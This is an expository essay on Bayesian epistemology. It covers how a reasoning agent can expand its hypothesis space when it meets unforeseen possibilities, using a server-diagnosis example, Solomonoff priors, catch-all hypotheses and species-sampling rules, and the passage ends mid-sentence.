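# How an AI should expand its hypothesis space when it meets possibilities it never modeled

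## What does it mean for an AI to meet a possibility it never modeled?

Awareness growth occurs when a reasoner starts to consider possibilities it had not considered before. Scientists go through it when they formulate a new theory, and a monitoring program goes through it when it has to handle a kind of failure its designers left out. The topic belongs to Bayesian epistemology, which studies how a rational agent should hold and revise degrees of belief. Philosophers of science first encountered it as the "problem of new theories", and computer scientists and economists have built formal models of it since the late 1980s. Awareness growth is hard for Bayesians to handle because their standard rule for learning works on a list of possibilities fixed in advance and has no step for adding to it.

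### Learning on a fixed list

A Bayesian reasoner has a *hypothesis space*, the set of possibilities to which it assigns probability. Its *credence* in a hypothesis is its degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. Its credences in rival hypotheses that together cover the space add up to 1. Its credences before it sees a piece of data are its *prior*. The probability of data E if hypothesis H is true, written P(E | H), is called the *likelihood*. When the reasoner learns E, it *conditionalizes*, which means that its new credence in each hypothesis equals its earlier credence in that hypothesis given E.

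P_new(H) = P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E) is the sum of likelihood times prior over every hypothesis in the space.

Suppose a server has failed, and the diagnostic agent that looks after it has credence 2/3 in a disk fault and 1/3 in a memory fault. It has never considered a power fault. The agent then finds corrupted files, which it would expect with probability 0.6 if the disk were at fault and 0.3 if the memory were. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.4 for the disk and 0.1 for the memory. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives new credences of 0.8 and 0.2.

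Now suppose the agent finds that the server restarts whenever the load rises, a common symptom of a failing power supply. A disk fault makes this very unlikely (say 0.02), and so does a memory fault (0.04). The two products are equal, so the agent ends with credence 1/2 in each. Both hypotheses predicted the data badly, but the agent is as certain as before that one of them is true, because dividing by P(E) scales the credences back up to a total of 1. Data can only move credence between hypotheses already in the space.

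Putting the power fault on the list with credence 0 would not help. The numerator of the formula would be 0 for any likelihood, so the credence would stay at 0 however often the server restarted. If the power fault is not on the list at all, the formula cannot be applied to it, because it has no prior P(H) and no likelihood.

The evidence itself can also fall outside the space. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson states conditionalization as a rule for propositions the agent already entertains. If an engineer says that the power supply may be failing, an agent that had never considered such a remark has no earlier credences conditional on it. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish ordinary learning, which constrains an agent's probabilities over a given space of possibilities, from awareness growth, which revises the space.

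### Uncertainty, credence 0 and unawareness

The diagnostic agent is uncertain whether the disk or the memory has failed, but it has no conception of the power fault. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, distinguishes lack of information, where an agent does not know which event occurred, from lack of conception, where it may never have thought of the event. Lack of conception also differs from what economists call ambiguity, in which an agent cannot assign probabilities to the contingencies it faces but is still aware of them.

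Everyday talk of being "unaware" blurs the difference between not foreseeing a possibility and knowing that you don't know something. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) describes a doctor fifty years earlier as unaware of AIDS, meaning that she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know.

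"Awareness" can still mean several things. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2015) distinguishes attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it. An agent built on a language model could have "power supply" in its vocabulary and still not consider any diagnosis that involves one. Steele and Stefánsson's broad definition counts this as unawareness, because it holds that an agent is aware of a possibility only if it could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. That definition is the useful one here because conditionalization fails in the same way whether the agent lacks the concept or merely overlooked it.

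Being unaware of an event is different from giving it credence 0. *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2013) shows how to tell the two apart from an agent's choices. An event is *null* for an agent if changing the outcomes of its options in that event never changes how the agent ranks those options. An agent that gives an event credence 0 treats the event as null, but not its negation, which it regards as certain. An agent that is unaware of the event treats both the event and its negation as null.

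Schipper's example is the sale of a firm that may face a lawsuit. Contract 1 pays the buyer 80 if the lawsuit happens and 100 if not. Contract 2 pays 100 either way. Contract 3 pays 100 if the lawsuit happens and 80 if not. A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability 0 is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 and strictly prefers contract 2 to contract 3. A buyer who is certain of the lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 and strictly prefers contract 2 to contract 1. Only a buyer who has never thought of the lawsuit is indifferent among all three. No assignment of probabilities can reproduce that pattern, because an event and its negation cannot both have probability 0.

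In the server example, an agent with credence 0 in a power fault will bet its entire budget that the power supply is sound, however small the gain, and will refuse the opposite bet. An unaware agent evaluates a contract as if the clause about the power supply were not there, so it will accept either bet and can be exploited from both sides.

The test can't always tell the two agents apart. If the bet uses only the agent's own terms ("the fault is in the disk or the memory"), both agents stake everything, since each gives that statement credence 1. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) gives an example in which the distinction is even harder to draw. One agent considers only oil prices of zero dollars or more. It can form the statement "the price is below $0" but takes it for a contradiction, although oil prices did briefly go negative early in the Covid pandemic.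 Negative prices are missing from this agent's model, but it would bet just like an agent that gave them credence 0.

As Schipper concedes, offering the bet may also end the unawareness it is meant to detect, since a buyer who reads the fine print may think of lawsuits for the first time. The observer might then see the buyer choose *f* over *g*, *g* over *h*, and then *h* over *f*, because *h* brought something new to mind. Such a cycle would show that the buyer had been unaware of something, but not what it was. So the test is more useful as a definition of the difference than as a laboratory procedure.

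### Refinement and expansion

A hypothesis space can grow by *refinement*, which splits an old possibility into finer ones, or by *expansion*, which adds a possibility outside all the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate both with a tenant who wonders whether to buy an apartment and at first considers only whether the rent will go up. Realizing that the landlord might sell is an expansion, because the apartment would then not be available at any rent. Realizing that interest rates might rise is a refinement, because each old scenario could happen with or without a rise in rates.

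Their formal definition starts from a finite set of basic propositions. A possibility assigns "true" or "false" to each, and its length is the number of propositions it makes true. Growth is pure expansion if there are more possibilities than before and none has become longer. It is pure refinement if there are more and some are longer. The diagnostic agent begins with "disk" and "memory", each of length one. Adding "power" is pure expansion, because it gives a third possibility of length one. Adding "intermittent" and "permanent" instead is pure refinement, because it gives four possibilities of length two, such as "disk and intermittent".

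A refinement can leave the old credences unchanged. "Disk" is now the union of its two versions, so the agent could divide the 2/3 between them. But in an expansion, disk and memory already have all the probability, so to give the power fault any probability, the agent must lower its credence in disk, memory or both.

de Canson sorts the cases into three kinds, using a wrapped book that the recipient expects to be a novel or a volume of poems. In *orthogonal* growth the new distinction cuts across all the old possibilities (hardback or paperback). In *internal* growth it divides one of them (prose poems or verse). In *lateral* growth the new possibility is incompatible with every old one (short stories). The server has a counterpart for each.

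| What the agent comes to consider | Its possibilities afterwards | Two-way division | Three-way division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault may be intermittent or permanent | disk (intermittent), disk (permanent), memory (intermittent), memory (permanent) | refinement | orthogonal |
| A memory fault may be a bad module or a loose one | disk, bad module, loose module | refinement | internal |
| The power supply may be at fault | disk, memory, power | expansion | lateral |

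de Canson goes on to argue that the distinction between lateral and internal growth does not hold up, because a fully rational agent always has a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the explicitly stated ones is true, and lateral growth merely splits it. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that every agent can be said to have one. The diagnostic agent, at any rate, does not: its 2/3 and 1/3 leave nothing over. For this agent the power fault is an expansion.

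### Why a single set of states is not enough

Before asking how such an agent should revise its beliefs, one needs a way to represent it, and this turns out to be harder than it looks. Models of knowledge in economics usually have one set of states, Ω. Each state is a complete description of how things might be, and an event is a set of states. For any event E, let K(E) be the set of states in which the agent knows E, and U(E) the set in which it is unaware of E. Dekel and colleagues ask for three things:

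- Plausibility: an agent unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that it is unaware of E in particular. (It may know that there is *something* it has missed.)
- AU introspection: an agent unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Models of knowledge normally add *necessitation*, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that the agent knows whatever is true in every state. These four conditions together rule out unawareness of anything. Let E be the power fault, and suppose that in some state the agent is unaware of it. By AU introspection it is unaware of the event U(E). Plausibility, applied to U(E), implies that it does not know that it does not know U(E). But by KU introspection the agent never knows U(E), so "the agent does not know U(E)" is true in every state and is simply Ω. The agent therefore fails to know Ω, which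 contradicts necessitation. With ¬ for "not", the whole proof is one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Weakening the assumptions about knowledge helps little. Replacing necessitation with monotonicity, the condition that an agent who knows E also knows whatever E implies, still implies that an agent unaware of even one thing knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues also try a much milder condition, that an agent aware of E knows trivial truths about E such as "E implies E". Under that condition, an agent unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing. The diagnostic agent is not like that, since it may know a great deal about disks.

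A story about Dr. Watson shows why economists could not capture unawareness, as they had hoped to, by letting agents reason badly about their own ignorance. A human intruder would make the dog bark, and a canine intruder would make the cat howl. On a silent night, Watson fails to infer that there was no intruder, and still considers a human intruder, a canine intruder and no intruder all possible. He does not know that there was a human intruder, and does not know that he does not know it, so he looks unaware of the possibility. But he is unaware of it only on the silent night, and the model makes him aware of the silent night as an event. He is therefore aware of being unaware of a human intruder, which is absurd.

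Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If the agent has never thought of power faults, its states should be less complete than the analyst's, and "the power supply has failed" should be neither true nor false in them.

Fritz and Lederman dispute that the theorem establishes the claim in its title, because the proof needs the three axioms to hold in every state of the model. Some states are there only to specify what the agent has in mind, and the informal case for the axioms doesn't apply to them. Fritz and Lederman construct a three-state model in which the axioms hold at the state meant to describe reality, necessitation holds everywhere, and the agent is still unaware of something. Their objection seems right, though limited in scope.

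However, Fritz and Lederman also prove a new impossibility result whose axioms need to hold at only one state. Suppose that an agent aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that an agent aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q. Any event E is the same set of states as "E and Ω", where Ω is the set of all states, so an agent aware of E is aware of Ω. Ω is the negation of the empty event, so the agent is also aware of the empty event. For any event F, the empty event is the same set as "the empty event and F", so the agent is aware of every event. Fritz and Lederman avoid this conclusion by arguing that the condition about "and" fails in some important senses of "aware". Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, also keeps a single state space, but does so by revising necessitation.

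### Several spaces joined by projections

Many economists have adopted a repair that replaces the single state space with several. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper 2004; final version 2006) uses a family of state spaces ordered by how much each can express. A projection maps each richer space to each poorer one below it by erasing the facts the poorer space has no terms for.

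Schipper's survey gives an example in which a firm is worth $100 a share. Its owner has thought of a lawsuit that would reduce that value by $20, but has never thought of an innovation that would add $20. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but never of the lawsuit. The model has four spaces: one with both facts (four states), one with only the lawsuit (two), one with only the innovation (two), and one with neither (one). The full state "innovation, no lawsuit" projects to "no lawsuit" in the owner's space and to "innovation" in the buyer's. Whichever full state is true, the owner considers both states in the lawsuit space possible. The model represents the owner's uncertainty about the lawsuit by including both of these states, and the owner's unawareness of the innovation by placing them in a space that cannot express it.

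The event "lawsuit" contains the lawsuit state in the owner's space and every more detailed version of that state in richer spaces. Its negation, "no lawsuit", is built the same way from the no-lawsuit state. The states in the buyer's space belong to neither event, which could not happen in a standard model, where the negation of an event contains every state outside it.

The 1998 proof fails here because "the agent does not know that it is unaware of E" now holds only in states that can express E, not in every state of every space. An agent must be aware of E to know that statement, so an unaware agent does not know it, as the plausibility axiom requires, and no contradiction follows. Heifetz and colleagues prove that all three axioms hold in their model while agents remain unaware of some things and know others.

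In Schipper's account of choice, an agent's credences cover one space, and the probability of an event which that space cannot express is undefined. A modeler can merge all the spaces into one and assign 0 to every state outside the agent's own space without changing the agent's choices. But those zeros are the modeler's bookkeeping, since nobody could sincerely report having credence 0 in something *because* they had never thought of it. If an engineer stored the zeros in the diagnostic agent as real credences, no number of restarts could ever raise them.

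Every state of a richer space has to project to a state in the poorer one. This is hard to do in the running example, because a power fault is not a more detailed version of a disk fault or a memory fault. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, models expansion with a leftover state. Someone sampling balls from an urn expects red with probability 1/2, blue with 1/4 and "a new color" with 1/4, and when a green ball turns up, the "new color" state splits. This suits an agent with awareness of unawareness, which means it knows there may be possibilities it has not thought of. An agent with 2/3 on the disk and 1/3 on the memory has no such state, so it needs something more like the approach of Steele and Stefánsson, who rebuild the space from the enlarged set of basic propositions and require no leftover.

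### What the agent still has to settle

Either way, the model describes the diagnostic agent before and after it thinks of the power supply but doesn't determine its new credences. Suppose the agent assigns a credence of 1/10 to a power fault. It could lower its credences in the old hypotheses proportionally, to 3/5 for the disk and 3/10 for the memory. This keeps their ratio at two to one, as the rule called reverse Bayesianism requires. It could also take the whole 1/10 from the memory fault, leaving 2/3 for the disk and 7/30 for the memory. Nothing so far favors either choice or explains why a power fault should get 1/10.

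The agent also has to work out what it should want. Schipper allows a separate utility function for each level of awareness, and expects that in reality preferences over outcomes will stay the same across levels only in rather special cases. For example, a person may love onions until they hear of a disease that onions are suspected of causing. An agent whose instructions mention only disks and memory has to work out what they imply about power supplies. In an ontological crisis, the new model no longer contains the things used to define the goal, so the agent has to work out what the goal now refers to.

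The agent also has to avoid being misled. Whoever suggests new possibilities to it influences what it believes, even without giving it evidence. Honest suggestions can do harm too if there are enough of them. If each new hypothesis takes a tenth of the credence in all the earlier ones, then after seven new hypotheses, the disk and memory explanations together have less than half the total credence.

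## Could a broad enough starting prior make expansion unnecessary?

An agent would never need to expand its hypothesis space if the space held every possibility from the start. It could give some credence to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Such a prior would already contain the new hypothesis, but no real computer can calculate with it. The agent could instead reserve some credence for "none of the above", perhaps using experience to estimate how often something new turns up. That could help it judge how seriously to take the unknown, but it would still have to think of the specific hypothesis, such as the power fault.

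### A prior over every program

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a prior that covers every computable hypothesis in advance. The agent codes its observations as a string of 0s and 1s, and each hypothesis is a program that predicts how the string goes on. If K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest program for hypothesis H, then

P(H) ≈ 2^(−K(H))

so each extra bit of program halves the prior. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend the scheme as doing justice to two old maxims. Epicurus advised people to keep every theory that fits the observations, while Occam's razor favors the simplest. Solomonoff's prior keeps them all and gives the simple ones more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter think one can recast any problem of inductive reasoning as the prediction of a sequence, and they suggest that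 Solomonoff has arguably solved the problem of formalizing optimal induction.

For the diagnostic agent, suppose the shortest program for a power fault is five bits longer than the shortest one for a disk fault. The power fault then starts with 1/32 of the disk fault's prior. Restarts under load have a probability of 0.02 given a disk fault. If their probability given a power fault is 0.64, which is 32 times as high, one observed restart makes the two hypotheses equally probable. A second, independent one makes the power fault 32 times as probable as the disk fault. The agent reaches this result by conditionalizing, without expanding its hypothesis space.

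*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) defines the prior over strings of data instead of hypotheses. The weight of a string b is the sum of 2^(−length) over the shortest inputs that make the machine's output begin with b. This is roughly the chance that the output would begin with b if the machine were fed random bits. To predict whether the next bit is 1, the agent divides the weight of "b followed by 1" by the weight of b. If the data come from any process whose probabilities a program can calculate, the predictions approach the best possible ones with probability 1.

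One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Suppose the agent has seen ten 0s. In an ordinary language, "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten 0s and then 1s forever", so the agent expects another 0. But someone could design a language in which switching to 1s after ten 0s is a basic instruction, and an agent using that language could expect a 1. Solomonoff's defenders reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. A fixed program can translate either language into the other, so program lengths differ by at most a constant, and the two agents' predictions almost surely converge. But the constant can be large, and we can't use eventual convergence to decide which agent is right about the eleventh bit.

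In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) see no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They point out that simple and complex things exist side by side, as molecules and mammals do. They are criticizing a measure of machine intelligence that weights environments by simplicity, as a simplicity prior weights hypotheses. Their objection is fair for the prior's early predictions, but it doesn't affect the long-run guarantee, which requires only that every computable hypothesis has some positive weight, however small.

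### What every computable learner misses

A more serious problem is that nobody can calculate Solomonoff's prior, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for an arbitrary string. An algorithm can search for a fixed time and use the shortest program it has found, and it can do better with more time. Solomonoff therefore regarded his prior as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Neth objects that the approximations lose the guarantee that made the standard attractive.

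The argument rests on a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Take any learner that a computer can run and that gives a probability to each possible next bit. Build a sequence D against it as follows:

1. Start with 0.
2. Calculate the learner's probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
3. If that probability is below 1/2, write 1. Otherwise write 0.
4. Go back to step 2.

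A computer can run the learner, so it can also produce D. But the learner never gives D's next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never predicts D better than a coin toss would. The probability it gives to the first n bits of D at least halves with each new bit, so the probability it gives to D as a whole is 0.

The missed pattern can be simple. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1 after k ones in n bits. After 0, that probability is 1/3, so D continues with 1. After 01, it is 1/2, so D continues with 0. After 010, it is 2/5, so D continues with 1. The result is the alternating sequence 010101.... Neth's own example is a learner that treats all strings of a given length as equally likely, and it misses the sequence of all 0s.

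An engineer could repair the learner by adding D to its space with a little credence. But the repaired learner also runs on a computer, so Putnam's recipe yields a new sequence that it misses. This can go on forever, and so no computable prior makes later expansion unnecessary in principle. (Some learners that add hypotheses one at a time do achieve truth-convergence, meaning that their predictions approach those of the true hypothesis once it is in the space.)

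Neth also points out that two computable approximations to Solomonoff's prior can miss different sequences, so one may give positive probability to something that the other gives 0. A theorem by Nielsen and Stewart then implies that the first must give some probability to *polarization*, in which the same evidence drives the two toward maximal disagreement. The effect of choosing a particular language or search method therefore need no longer disappear as evidence accumulates. Requiring all acceptable approximations to give probability 0 to the same things would prevent this, but they would then all rule out the same computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff wanted to avoid.

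Putnam's recipe runs the learner at every step, so a very powerful learner may miss only patterns that nothing in a server room would produce, unless an opponent with a copy of the learner produces them on purpose. The more common problem is that, with limited computing power, an agent can search only short, fast programs, and a detailed model of a failing power supply may be long and slow.

### Keeping credence back for "none of the above"

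A catch-all requires much less of the agent. Suppose the diagnostic agent starts with credence 0.6 in a disk fault, 0.3 in a memory fault and 0.1 in "something else". The last hypothesis is a catch-all, a name the philosopher Abner Shimony introduced in 1970. However, as de Canson recounts, Shimony did not want scientists to calculate with catch-alls. He proposed that they mark out a "local" universe of discourse for each investigation and apply the probability axioms only inside it.

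Wesley Salmon explained the reluctance in 1990, when he complained of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability. A disk fault makes definite predictions, but "something else" covers every theory nobody has thought of, and it is hard to see what those theories jointly predict. In the server example, the agent's conclusion depends almost entirely on how likely restarts under load are given "something else", and the agent seems to have no basis for that number. If the likelihood is 0.02, the same as for a disk fault, the catch-all has a credence of about 0.08 after one such observation. If the likelihood is 0.5, the credence is about 0.68.

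de Canson replies that one can know a good deal about a hypothesis without knowing its content. In her example of the wrapped book, the recipient may know that the giver loves experimental literature, and so has good reason to expect something other than a novel or a volume of poems. A physicist who knows how many successful theories later fell may be confident that the true one is still unwritten. The diagnostic agent could be in the same position. If a tenth of past failures turned out to have neither a disk nor a memory fault behind them, and half of those involved restarts, it has grounds for both of the numbers it needs.

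She also doubts that anything sets catch-alls apart from ordinary hypotheses. Understanding a hypothesis can't require listing every instance of it, since nobody can list every novel either. If it requires only recognizing an instance on sight, catch-alls pass, because the recipient would recognize a book that is neither a novel nor poetry. Ordinary hypotheses can also be just as intractable as catch-alls. A layperson who has heard that the candidates in fundamental physics are "supersymmetry" and "quantum gravity" knows no more about what either predicts than about what "some other theory" predicts. If Bayesians had to give up every hypothesis whose relation to the evidence is unclear, they would have to give up much of their work.

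In her view, all awareness growth is refinement, with each new possibility splitting off from a catch-all. This requires the agent to have a catch-all from the start. She argues that orthodox Bayesians do, because their credences must cover the negation of whatever they consider. For example, the negation of "novel or poems" is "something else". Steele and Stefánsson prefer to allow expansion, but they concede that her view is more elegant than theirs.

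de Canson's case against Salmon is persuasive. A catch-all can have a well-founded credence, and sometimes a well-founded likelihood. But refinement helps only agents that left something over, which the diagnostic agent at first did not. If orthodoxy credits it with a catch-all, that catch-all has credence 0, and so does every hypothesis the agent later splits off from it. Even an agent with 0.1 to spare has to decide how much of the 0.1 goes to the power fault, and conditionalization is silent on that. Open-minded Bayesianism, due to Wenmackers and Romeijn, leaves the catch-all's credence indefinite or gives it none at all.

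An example from economics shows how artificial such a prior can be. Cogley and Sargent wanted to explain why the US Federal Reserve was slow to adopt a low-inflation policy in the 1970s, and modeled it as a Bayesian that averages over three models of the economy. Their analysis begins in 1960, before economists had developed two of the three models, yet it gives each of those two a prior of 0.01. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, comment that in 1959 both models belonged in an unnamed residual. Cogley and Sargent could assign each a separate prior only because they were writing after both had been developed.

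### Estimating the chance of something new

Where failures recur, an agent can learn from its record how often to expect a new kind. Statisticians call this the species sampling problem, after the naturalist who wonders whether the next animal in the trap will belong to an unknown species. Augustus De Morgan gave what is probably the oldest explicit rule in 1838. After n draws, the chance that the next one is of a new kind is 1/(n + 1). Warren Ewens's model from population genetics (1972) generalizes it with a parameter θ greater than 0:

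P(next draw is of a new kind) = θ/(θ + n)

P(next draw is of known kind j) = n_j/(θ + n)

Here n_j is the number of times kind j has come up so far. With θ = 1 this is De Morgan's rule.

Suppose the agent has diagnosed nine failures, six in the disk and three in the memory. With θ = 1 and n = 9, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is 1/10. The disk gets 6/10 and the memory 3/10. Taking a tenth proportionally from the agent's original credences gave the same figures, but here the tenth follows from θ and n. If the next failure is in the power supply, the credences for the one after it are 6/11 for the disk, 3/11 for the memory, 1/11 for the power supply and 1/11 for another new kind.

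You can get the same numbers by drawing from an urn that starts with one black ball of weight θ. Each colored ball drawn goes back with another of its color, and the black ball goes back with a ball of a color not yet in the urn. Because the black ball keeps its weight, new colors become rarer as the urn fills but never impossible. With θ = 1, the agent should expect about 2.8 kinds of fault in nine failures and about 5.2 in a hundred.

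*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) explains how an agent can have credences about things it has never conceived of. The agent can't name the faults it has yet to meet, but it can consider patterns such as "the first two failures will have the same cause and the third a different one". If every failure arises in the same way, it should find that pattern as likely as "the last two will have the same cause and the first a different one". Schipper requires any two patterns to be equally likely if they have the same number of causes that appear once, the same number that appear twice, and so on. Given further conditions on what the chances may depend on, the agent's preferences among bets yield Ewens's rule.

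θ then becomes something an observer can measure. After the first draw, offer the agent a bet that pays 1 if the second draw is of a new kind, and find the sure payment z that it considers exactly as good. For an agent that values money linearly, θ = z/(1 − z). An agent that would swap the bet for 0.5 has θ = 1. One that holds out for 0.9 has θ = 9, and after nine draws it still gives novelty a chance of 1/2. Experience overrides the starting opinion only when n is large compared with θ.

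Oddly, the chance of novelty under Ewens's rule depends on the number of draws but not on how many of them were new. An agent that has met nine different faults in nine failures gives the same probability to a new fault next as one that has met the same fault nine times. Pitman and Zabell's rule adds a second parameter, α, which is at least 0 and less than 1. After k kinds have appeared in n draws, the chance of a new one is (αk + θ)/(n + θ), and the rule subtracts α from the count of each known kind.

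| Nine failures so far | Chance of a new kind, θ = 1 and α = 0 | Chance of a new kind, θ = 1 and α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| All of one kind | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Two kinds | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Nine kinds | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The rule with α = 1/2 is clearly better for a monitoring program that keeps encountering new kinds. Under both rules, discovering a new kind leaves the ratios between the chances of the old kinds unchanged. Schipper shows that the symmetry condition alone does not ensure this, and a rule that Kuipers proposed in 1973 does not preserve the ratios.

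The method has narrow limits, as Schipper acknowledges. It assumes that the sampling process stays the same, so it offers little help after a software update changes how the servers fail. It also addresses only whether a new fault will occur, not what the fault will be like, so a discovery can't overturn the agent's understanding of the faults it already knows. Finally, the method needs a series of similar draws to count, which a physicist wondering whether there is a better theory of gravity doesn't have.

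### Putting a value on outcomes with no description

An agent that has to act needs to know both how probable an unknown outcome is and how good or bad it would be. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, derive both from the agent's choices. They illustrate the model with two medications for the same illness. The old one has been in use for years, while the new one did better in tests but may have side effects that no one can yet describe. The known outcomes are success and failure, and x stands for "none of the above".

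A state specifies what each medication would do. Two medications with three possible outcomes each (success, failure, and x, an outcome never seen before) give 3 × 3 = 9 states. The agent can fully describe the four states that contain only success and failure. The other five contain x. Karni and Vierø require that every bet the agent considers can be settled. A promise to pay x couldn't be kept in a state where no such outcome occurs, so they allow bets to pay x only in the five states that contain it. Given the usual axioms of expected utility and some conditions suited to this restriction, the agent behaves as if it had a probability for each of the nine states and a utility for x. A high utility for x represents excitement about the unknown, and a low one represents fear.

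Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old medication succeeds with probability 0.7 and never leads to x. The new one succeeds with probability 0.75, fails with probability 0.15 and leads to x with probability 0.1. Its expected value is 0.75 + 0.1 × u(x), so the agent prefers it if u(x) is above −0.5 and the old one if u(x) is below that. An agent that left x out and rescaled the remaining probabilities would give the new medication a success rate of 0.83 and choose it regardless of u(x).

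An agent's choices can also reveal that it suspects it is missing something. It could be offered two bets, one on the old medication and one on the new, each paying the value of success if that medication works and the value of failure otherwise. If the agent considers only success and failure, each bet is worth the same to it as taking the medication. So if it prefers the bet on the new medication but takes the old one, it must have some further outcome in mind.

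Adding "none of the above" (x) to the list of prizes in a standard model would not achieve the same thing. In standard models, agents can choose among all combinations of prizes, including an option that pays x for certain, which nobody could deliver. These models also keep the set of states fixed, so they can't represent the probability of a discovery or how it changes afterwards. In Karni and Vierø's model, the discovery of a third outcome increases the number of states from nine to sixteen, nine of them fully describable. The ratios between the probabilities of the four original describable states stay the same, but the total probability of the states that contain x may fall, rise or stay the same. Some discoveries leave less to find, as when explorers mapped a new region of the Earth, while others raise new questions, as the discovery of the structure of DNA did. The model allows for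 both but doesn't predict which will happen. Pitman and Zabell's rule is more definite, since it implies that a discovery raises the chance of further novelty whenever α is larger than that chance was before.

Long-term plans are harder still. In *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, Vierø (2021) extends the model to many periods and finds that the agent can no longer plan for every contingency, because it can't describe some of the situations it may face or know what it will want in them. It has to plan with an estimate of its future utility function. One of her axioms keeps this manageable by letting the agent lump undiscovered outcomes together. When its awareness grows, the agent may abandon its plan and still maintain that the plan was right given what it knew at the time.

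### A space can also be too large

Dominitz and Manski's paper on superintelligence explains why including as many possibilities as one can is also a mistake. Decision theorists call an action *dominated* if some other action does at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one, and they nearly all agree that an agent should discard such actions. If the diagnostic agent considers only disk and memory faults, replacing the power supply costs money and never helps, so the agent discards the right repair before it considers any probabilities. If it considers every far-fetched possibility, each repair is best in some of them, so it can't discard any. Dominitz and Manski therefore recommend a "realistic" state space, though they admit that this only moves the vagueness to the word "realistic".

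Their later paper tries to make including a state a matter of degree. It assigns each state s, including an unnamed residual state r, a *degree of membership* μ(s) between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the state is impossible. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1, so an agent that thinks of the power fault can give it a degree of 0.5 without lowering the degrees for the disk or the memory.

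This makes a difference under some decision rules but not others. With a finite list of states, an agent that multiplies each outcome's value by the state's degree and adds up the results makes the same choices as a Bayesian who first divides the degrees by their total. The choices can differ under *minimax regret*, a rule for agents that do not trust their probabilities. An action's regret in a state is how far its value falls short of the best action's value there, and the agent picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Dominitz and Manski multiply each regret by the state's degree of membership. They find that the same adjustment fails for *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. If all values are positive, an impossible state, with degree 0, contributes a value of 0, which becomes the worst case for every action, so the rule ranks all actions equally.

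Suppose the agent must either keep the failing server running after a repair or retire it.

| State | Degree of membership | Value of keeping it | Value of retiring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk fault | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Memory fault | 0.8 | 4 | 6 |

The largest weighted regret of keeping the server is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and that of retiring it is 1 × 4 = 4, so the agent keeps it. This can change if the residual state has a degree of 0.3. The agent can't say what either action would be worth in that state, but it may be able to set bounds. If it judges that retiring the server would be better there by between 0 and 20, the largest weighted regret of keeping it rises to 0.3 × 20 = 6, and the agent retires it. It would still keep the server if the degree were below 0.2. Adding up weighted values doesn't settle the choice, because keeping the server leads by 2.4 on the listed states and the residual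 state could reduce that lead by anything from 0 to 6.

This gives a precise form to the precautionary principle, which favors safe options over ones open to unpleasant surprises. To apply it, the agent needs a degree of membership for the unknown and a limit on how bad the unknown could be, but not a probability. The decision about the server depended on both the degree and the limit. Dominitz and Manski plan to find out whether real decision makers can supply degrees of membership, and they concede that the degree for the residual state may be hard to give.

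## How can an agent tell that its hypothesis space is too small?

An agent that keeps some credence in "something else" may see that credence rise when its explicit hypotheses predict the data badly. If the explicit hypotheses already hold all the credence, conditionalizing gives no such warning. Credence often concentrates on fewer hypotheses as data come in, which looks just like learning. To notice that something is missing, the agent has to check how well its hypotheses fit the data, not only which one fits best. Sometimes it also has to act differently to get data that could reveal what is missing.

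### Growing confidence in the least bad hypothesis

Suppose the power supply is failing, and the server restarts in 64% of load peaks. The diagnostic agent considers only a disk fault, which would cause a restart in 2% of peaks, and a memory fault, which would cause a restart in 4%. It starts with credence 1/2 in each. Each restart doubles the odds in favor of the memory fault, while each peak without a restart lowers them by only about 2%. After 25 peaks and 16 restarts, the agent's credence in a memory fault is about 0.99998, although a memory fault should have caused only about one restart.

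Statisticians call such a learner *misspecified*. They measure how far a hypothesis H is from the truth by its *divergence rate*:

h(H) = limit of (1/n) × E[log₂( p(x₁…xₙ) / P(x₁…xₙ | H) )] as n grows

Here p is the true distribution of the data x₁…xₙ, and E is the average under p. The rate is 0 for the true hypothesis and grows as the predictions get worse. It is 2.68 bits per peak for the disk fault and 2.05 for the memory fault.

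Robert Berk proved in the 1960s that, for independent data, credence collects on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extended the result to data with complicated dependencies, given certain conditions on how the prior suits the data source. If h_min is the smallest rate available in the space, then

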